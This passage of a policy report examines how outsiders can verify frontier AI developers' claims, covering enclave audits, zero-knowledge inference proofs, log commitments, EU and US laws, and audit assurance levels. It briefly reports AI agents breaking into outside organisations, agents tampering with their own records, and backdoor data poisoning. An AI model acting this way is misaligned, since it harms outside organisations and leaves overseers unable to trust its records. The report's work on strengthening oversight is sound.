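6. The enclave decrypts the files, calculates their hashes and compares the company's file with the published hash.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result, with a signed statement that links it to the hashes of the model and the test. A public log keeps the statement.

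Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system much like this in *Attestable Audits* (2025). In their design, the evaluator and a regulator agree on the test code and questions, and the company sees neither, so it can't train its model to pass the test. The company can accept code it hasn't read because the code runs in a sandbox, an isolated space inside the enclave, and outputs only one aggregated result.

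The system can also run the model for the public after the audit. The enclave loads the model, checks that its hash matches the audited one, and signs each answer. This would stop a company from showing auditors a fairer model than the one its customers get, as long as customers insist on signed answers.

### What the enclave audit cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, using 500 prompts for each. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor in a rented Amazon server, so they had to compress the model to fit.

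| | Enclave | Same processor type, no enclave | Graphics chip (GPU), no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for the ordinary processor without the enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, based on the prices in the table. Most of that difference comes from the slow processor, since adding the enclave only about doubled the cost.

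Some newer GPUs can work as enclaves. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements in which running an Nvidia H100 as an enclave reduced its output by 2.9% when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. Loss of output is therefore no longer a serious objection to enclaves. But the largest models run on many GPUs, and when Schnabl and colleagues wrote their paper, an enclave could not span more than one.

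An auditor who can only fit a compressed model into the enclave also has to decide how far the result applies to the full model. The enclave can certify that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed Llama gave fewer correct answers than the full model, partly because of the compression and partly because the two tests allowed different amounts of text.

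### How a zero-knowledge proof works

An enclave requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. The company does the calculation on its own computers and publishes the answer with a proof that the answer was calculated correctly from the files the company had committed to. The proof reveals nothing else about the files.

To make such a proof, the company turns each step of the calculation into an equation that is easy to check. Suppose a program divides 17 by 5 and rounds down to 3. The numbers have to satisfy

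a = b × c + r, with 0 ≤ r < c

which they do, because 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. A large calculation produces billions of such equations, so the verifier can't check them one by one, and the numbers in them are secret anyway. The proof system therefore combines the equations into polynomials and checks these at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the company cheated in even one step, a point chosen at random from an enormous range will almost certainly expose it. Extra random numbers hide the secret values during the check.

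*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that uses cryptographic proofs. The company publishes hashes of its training data and finished model, with a proof that training on this data produced this model. Anyone can then send the company a question written as a program. The company runs the program and publishes the answer with a second proof. Checking a proof takes about a hundredth of a second.

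| Audit | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a film recommender rank an item lower than it should? (accurate to within 5 percentage points) | About 900,000 film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1 percentage point | The same ratings | $10.59 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | The same ratings | $8,456 |
| Do the training images include any that resemble a copyright holder's? | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |

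The first two costs differ because an estimate five times as precise needs about 25 times as many samples. The third audit costs much more because the company has to prove two training runs, at roughly $4,200 each.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that a financial audit of a large American company costs $13 million on average. The comparison favors their method, because they audited one small model and a financial auditor examines a whole company. Their method also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights.

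### Proving which model answered

Proofs for large language models have become practical only recently. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They would also help an auditor check whether the public gets the model that passed the test.

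FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for provable inference, worked on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve hides the weights and produces a proof of about 19 megabytes. One H100 can process about 111 tokens a second, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which also gives the preceding figures. At that rate, a million tokens would take two and a half hours. Anthropic has released the software as open source, and its overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

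By default, FlashProve's proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Chatbots usually choose words with some randomness, which FlashProve does not check, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

Solberg's system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. Making a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text, and costs 6.4 cents in computing for 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and an outsider could work out the model's weights from about 20,000 of them. For now, Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

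FlashProve and Sable both replace the model's usual arithmetic, which can give slightly different results on different machines, with whole-number arithmetic. This changes the model slightly. With FlashProve, the most likely next token differed from the original model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. With Sable, it differed at 13.7%. A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers for the proof to apply to the model they use.

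Song avoids this by checking the usual arithmetic and allowing for rounding errors. The system checks a random selection of steps, and by default it accepts a reply with almost half of the computation wrong. This catches a provider that swaps in a cheaper model for a whole reply, but not one that alters a few words. Stricter settings require more computation. Song's system also commits the provider to its hidden instructions, which FlashProve does not. The same model can behave very differently with different instructions, so an auditor would want proof of both the model and the instructions.

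### Proving one reply in a hundred

A provider can commit to all its replies by publishing hashes, then prove only a random 1% that it could not predict. If proving a reply takes about 100 times as much computation as generating it, this would roughly double the provider's computing costs. Song's plan for keeping costs down relies on this sampling.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how often it cheats. If the provider had to prove a random sample of 100 out of 10,000 replies, the chance of catching it would be 99.4% if it used a cheaper model for 5% of the replies, but only about 10% if it did so for 0.1%. Sampling therefore works well against a provider that swaps models to save money, because it has to do this often to save much, but poorly against one that gives false answers on a few sensitive subjects.

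*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, where the evidence has to rest on cryptography alone and others may want to check it again later. It recommends sampling for large volumes of traffic, and enclaves where everyone involved trusts the hardware. The difference in speed supports this, since a GPU enclave slows a model down by a few per cent, while generating a proof takes dozens of times as long as generating the answer.

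### What a hash leaves out

A hash proves that a file has not changed since the company published the hash, but it does not show what the company left out beforehand. In the earlier example of a company with ten products, the company could commit to the logs of nine and let an enclave calculate the failure rate. The hash would match and the attestation would be valid, but the calculated rate would be 0.1% when the true rate was 0.59%. Readers might trust the wrong figure more because it came with an attestation.

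The secure environments that EU regulators can require for platform data have the same limitation, because they can't show whether the platform extracted everything.

Training data is a partial exception. If a company proves that it produced a model by training on a particular dataset, as in ZkAudit, it can't have left out anything used in the training, because omitting a document would have led to different weights. But if the training started from a model that somebody else had already trained, the proof doesn't cover that earlier model's training data. The proof also doesn't protect against a company that has manipulated the data, for instance by planting examples that make the model misbehave on a secret signal. Nobody has yet proved a training run near the scale of a frontier model.

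Usage logs and internal test results have no such link, because removing a log entry changes nothing else. These records would best reveal how often a product fails and what the company knew about the failures.

### Questions that nobody thought to ask

In an enclave audit, the two sides agree on the program and its outputs before anyone sees a result. This suits a test with a clear question but makes an investigation much harder. The investigators at OpenAI misunderstood an agent's name until they saw fuller records. If they had been limited to approved programs, they might have kept counting the wrong thing.

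A single number can also hide the most important finding. An evaluator who learns that 2.4% of answers were toxic does not know whether the failures were spread evenly across languages or nearly all in one. To find out, the evaluator needs another program and another approval. A company can refuse a program that would embarrass it if it reviews each one, and can withhold unexpected results if it inspects them before release, as EleutherAI did.

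Companies still have good reason to restrict the outputs, because harmless totals can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an evaluator runs a program that counts the users who asked a chatbot about cancer, and gets 12. If the evaluator runs it again without one particular user and gets 11, the evaluator learns that this user asked about cancer, which neither total revealed alone. A company therefore has to limit how many queries an evaluator can run, or add random noise to the answers, as Facebook did with its dataset of shared links.

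As a compromise, the company could release a small sample of the underlying records when a result is puzzling. OpenMined suggests this for the documents its search missed. It would also help if evaluators could publish a list of the programs a company refused to run, as Transluce can with refused requests at OpenAI.

A program cannot gather or interpret some kinds of evidence. An enclave could have calculated METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress from secret benchmark scores, so that others could trust the arithmetic without seeing the scores, but people would still have been needed to interview fifteen employees and decide what to make of their disagreement.

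### Flaws in enclaves

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves' protections. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks from 2021, 2024 and 2025. One inferred secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory, another sent the processor malicious interrupts, and the third made two addresses refer to the same piece of memory. These attacks are especially worrying in an audit because the enclave may be on the company's premises, where its staff can handle the machine for as long as they like.

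The chip's signed statement includes the version of the enclave's software, so evaluators can reject versions with known flaws. This doesn't protect them against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

Another defence is to run the same audit on chips from different manufacturers. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of two systems has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, independently of the other. An attacker can forge the result on both systems only if both are flawed, which has a 0.25% chance. But the attacker can steal the model if either one is flawed, which has an almost 10% chance. Evaluators would therefore usually prefer two systems, while companies would usually prefer one.

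### Making omissions harder to hide

A company can choose its evidence to suit an audit only if it knows about the audit when it commits to that evidence. One remedy is to have it publish a hash of its logs every night. If an evaluator later asks about March, the company can't edit the March logs without anyone noticing. It could still have left records out at the time, but it would have had to guess which ones an evaluator would ask about. In the investigation at OpenAI, where agents had tampered with some of their own records, nightly hashes would have revealed later changes to the transcripts, but they would not have filled the gaps or exposed anything faked before the hash.

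A second remedy is to sample live traffic at random instead of asking the company for a selection. A program could keep one in every thousand requests as they arrive, using a public source of random numbers to choose them. ZkAudit similarly uses public random numbers to fix the order of the training data, so that the developer can't choose a convenient one. The program has to cover every product, however, and the evaluator still needs a way to check that it does.

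Evaluators could do so by sending requests of their own. They would use the company's products as ordinary customers and later ask for proof that the committed logs include their requests. A company can prove this for a single record without showing the others if it arranges the hashes in a tree, where each hash is calculated from those below it. If the company has left out a tenth of its traffic, and the evaluator sends 30 requests that are typical of that traffic, the chance that all of them appear in the logs is

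0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

so the evaluator would discover the omission about 96% of the time. This fails if the company recognises the evaluator's accounts, or if the missing product is one that the evaluator can't buy, such as a system for hospitals.

The third remedy is to compare the committed data with figures from other sources. Business customers usually pay by the token and keep their invoices. If a random sample of customers had paid for 50 million tokens in March, and the logs showed only 45 million for them, a tenth of their usage would be missing from the logs. The evaluator would not know why, but could ask about that specific gap.

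Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest case, because they have no outside customers who could send test requests or keep invoices. An evaluator could compare the logs with the computing power the company used. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider has records of that use, but a company that owns its data centres keeps both those records and the logs itself.

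## Laws and standards on access to frontier AI developers

Unlike a cryptographic proof, a law can make a developer commit records it would rather keep private. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to order developers of general-purpose AI models to hand over documents and open their models for testing. The California and New York laws and the White House Accord mostly call for developers to describe their own precautions or hire their own auditors. American regulators and courts can also subpoena a developer's records, but usually only when they already suspect that it broke a law.

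### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk." It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which includes all the leading models. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the main enforcement powers.

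| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others evaluate it, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines also apply to a developer that refuses access to a model or answers a request incompletely or misleadingly. For example, a company that supplied genuine logs from nine of its ten products would risk a fine if the Commission had asked for logs from all ten.

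The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has received are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. The developer could not choose or dismiss these experts. But they would work for the Commission under a duty of confidentiality, so the public might learn little of what they found. These articles give no right of access to evaluators whom the Commission has not appointed.

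### How far the Commission has gone

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 developers received requests. Cornelißen notes that most of them had not already been talking to the office informally.

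OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents after their AI agents broke into outside organisations that summer. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

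In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

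The Commission has therefore used its power to ask questions, but it has not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month wait for Anthropic's model. Companies may agree to requests for access faster now that the Commission can order it, but it is too early to tell.

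It is also unclear whether the powers cover unreleased models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described them as allowing evaluation before release. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say this puts such testing outside the Commission's powers. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents ran on an internal research model. The Commission evidently reads its powers more broadly, since it is asking about these incidents.

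Civil society organisations and researchers have urged EU leaders in an open letter to move on to evaluations and fines. According to Uuk, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they call for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures on computing power and test results.

### What the Code of Practice asks

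The AI Act does not specify how much access outside evaluators should get. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. A developer that does not sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The developer chooses the evaluators and sends any reports they produce to the AI Office.

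The code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely, but says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic gave evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than a week. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days. These periods show how far practice had to change, but they don't show that either company broke the law, because the tests took place before the Commission could enforce the Act.

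### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues defined three concrete levels of "appropriate." They matched each level to one of the standards the code mentions: "best practice," "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| | Access Level 1 (best practice) | Access Level 2 (state of the art) | Access Level 3 (more innovative) |
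|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, and the option to turn safety filters off | Also word probabilities, the filters' responses, control over how the model picks its words, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Also the model's full internals, any kind of fine-tuning, and the filters themselves |
| Information | The hidden instructions, the subjects covered in training, how well the safeguards perform, and the company's statements about its own tests | Also how the company ran its tests, and the tools and settings the released system uses | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports with transcripts |
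| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it may be suitable | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in abilities | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

METR's test of o3 did not meet even the first level, because METR had no access to the chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, or white-box access to a model with secret weights. They still consider the second level clearly achievable, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably address any that remain.

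A company can combine different levels of access, for example by giving evaluators a lot of information but little access to the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't fully replace another, because an evaluator who knows all the training data may still miss a hidden trigger that is easier to find in the model's internals.

The levels are one interpretation of the code and are not binding. For example, the code explicitly calls for access to model versions with the fewest safeguards only for testing after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. The inference is reasonable, but a developer could dispute it.

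Another problem with using "best practice" as a standard is that it depends on what companies already do. If they all give evaluators very little access, that becomes the norm. The 20-day figure avoids this problem because the code specifies it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to do so. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from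 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

The law makes selective disclosure riskier. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report serious dangers, and requires an anonymous internal channel for their concerns. Developers can redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In METR's pilot with four developers, by contrast, companies could redact facts without readers learning that anything was missing.

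Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The developers write these summaries themselves, and the law gives the office no power to inspect the models.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long examined banks, will oversee developers. The RAISE Act does not require developers to give outside evaluators access.

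### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives outside auditors a larger role than either state law does, but it is not legally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed it in September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that the accord named no auditors.

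In December the companies agreed on dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
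| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will hire them a month before the standards for the controls are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing which standards the company must meet. Because each company sets its own internal standards, it could pass an audit by setting easy ones.

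Two executives at auditing firms have called for rules on who may do this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argued that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms could win business from such rules, but their concern is sound. New York City's hiring law showed that requiring an audit achieves little if the auditor has no right to the data, and the Accord's audits are not even legally required.

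The Accord and the two state laws compare as follows.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside evaluation required? | No, only disclosure of whether and how the developer used it | No, as in California | Promised, but not by law |
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer | The developer | The company |
| What must the developer show? | A safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and serious incidents | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The published deadlines do not say what auditors will see |
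| Who receives the findings? | The public gets summaries, and the state gets incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The public and the new state office | A board committee reviews compliance, and there is no stated duty to publish |
| What follows a refusal? | Up to $1 million per violation for breaking the disclosure rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No legal penalty |

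For a company with annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. But fines only deter violations that the regulator can discover, and California's Attorney General would often need a whistleblower to discover one.

### Proposals for a federal law

The US government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026). In June 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to work with industry on a voluntary basis to find software flaws.

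Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A violation lasting a year could therefore cost about $91 million.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in November, in the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier." He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers, and would let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sixty days is about 43 working days, twice the minimum in the EU code, which could give evaluators time to design tests for the new model. Neither plan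 had become law by early December.

### How much an audit can claim

A law that requires an audit also has to say how thorough it should be, because companies can use "audit" to mean anything from a document review to a long investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which base the confidence an auditor may claim on the access it had and the assumptions it had to make.

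At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice. At the second level, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole company. At the third, they take still less for granted. At the fourth, they can rule out any deception large enough to change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

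Suppose a company says its monitors cover all internal use of a model. At the first level, an auditor could test a monitor and report the company's statement about coverage. At the second, the auditor could compare the statement with system records and interviews. At the fourth, the auditor would also have to detect whether the company had falsified or left out records.

By this standard, METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits the first level, because METR assumed that OpenAI's statements were true. METR's November assessment of Anthropic came closer to the second level. It used interviews and internal data from across the company, but covered only one question.

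Assurance levels and Charnock and colleagues' access levels measure different things. An evaluator could have all of a model's weights and still be unable to tell whether the company had provided the right model.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, for example when the company updates the model. Otherwise a company could keep advertising an audit of a product it no longer sells. They recommend that boards and sometimes regulators receive the full report even if the public gets a redacted one. That would partly make up for redactions like those in METR's assessment, because someone with power over the company would see the evidence.

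### Testing without permission

Researchers can also examine a public model without being invited, but the company may suspend their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to sue people who test the company's models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find, and the technical one protects them from losing their accounts. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal.

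The second part matters because a suspension can end a study without a lawsuit, and because a company could otherwise use its terms of service to choose its critics. Since criminals could pose as researchers, Longpre and colleagues would judge people by their conduct, such as whether they reported a flaw before publishing it. Brundage and colleagues likewise favour "targeted" safe harbours that apply only to auditors who follow established good practice, so careless auditors remain liable for any harm they cause.

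Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws under their disclosure policies. These policies were written for software flaws and may not protect someone who studies whether a chatbot gives biased or dangerous advice. Signatories of the EU code go further by promising no legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing users' data. But this promise appears in the rules for evaluators whom companies give access after a model's release, so it may not protect researchers who never applied for access.

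A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors or other companies. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing technical controls. A law could protect researchers more firmly, but a safe harbour would still give them only what ordinary users can see, so it can't replace access to internal models or records.

### What compulsory access would cost

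Security is the most serious objection to compulsory access. Access creates a risk of leaks, and evaluators can also cause harm by accident, as the UK institute did when its test agents acted against real people. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a visitor opens, and reading rooms on company premises. These precautions also protect trade secrets, but they take up skilled staff's time. A common standard would at least save companies from negotiating new terms for every evaluation.

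Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of giving access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often invite outside evaluators when no law requires it. But this shows only that companies find the access they choose to give worthwhile. Deeper access would burden them more and could reveal more that they would rather keep private.

If a law specifies an audit procedure too exactly, box-ticking is likely. Auditors may keep running the required tests long after models have changed, and companies can prepare for them. A vague law lets a company interpret "appropriate" access as whatever it is already willing to give. The EU's approach is a reasonable compromise because its code can change faster than the law and its regulator can demand more access. Brundage and colleagues would add a body that inspects the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors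 after the Enron scandal.

Critics of regulation also worry about capture, in which large companies support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. A revenue threshold like California's reduces this danger. Capture can also affect evaluators, so Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, and payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

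A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of qualified evaluators need not rule out a mandate for the largest developers. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 140 working days. Two such assessments a year at each of the six companies in the Accord would take about 1,700 days, or the full-time work of eight people. Complete audits would cover many more subjects, so they might take ten times as many people. Eighty people is a small number for this industry, though it is harder to find 80 who understand frontier models, can pass security checks and do not want to work for a developer. If a law required deep audits of all developers at once, companies would probably hire less qualified firms, so it would make sense to start with the few developers whose models pose the greatest risks.
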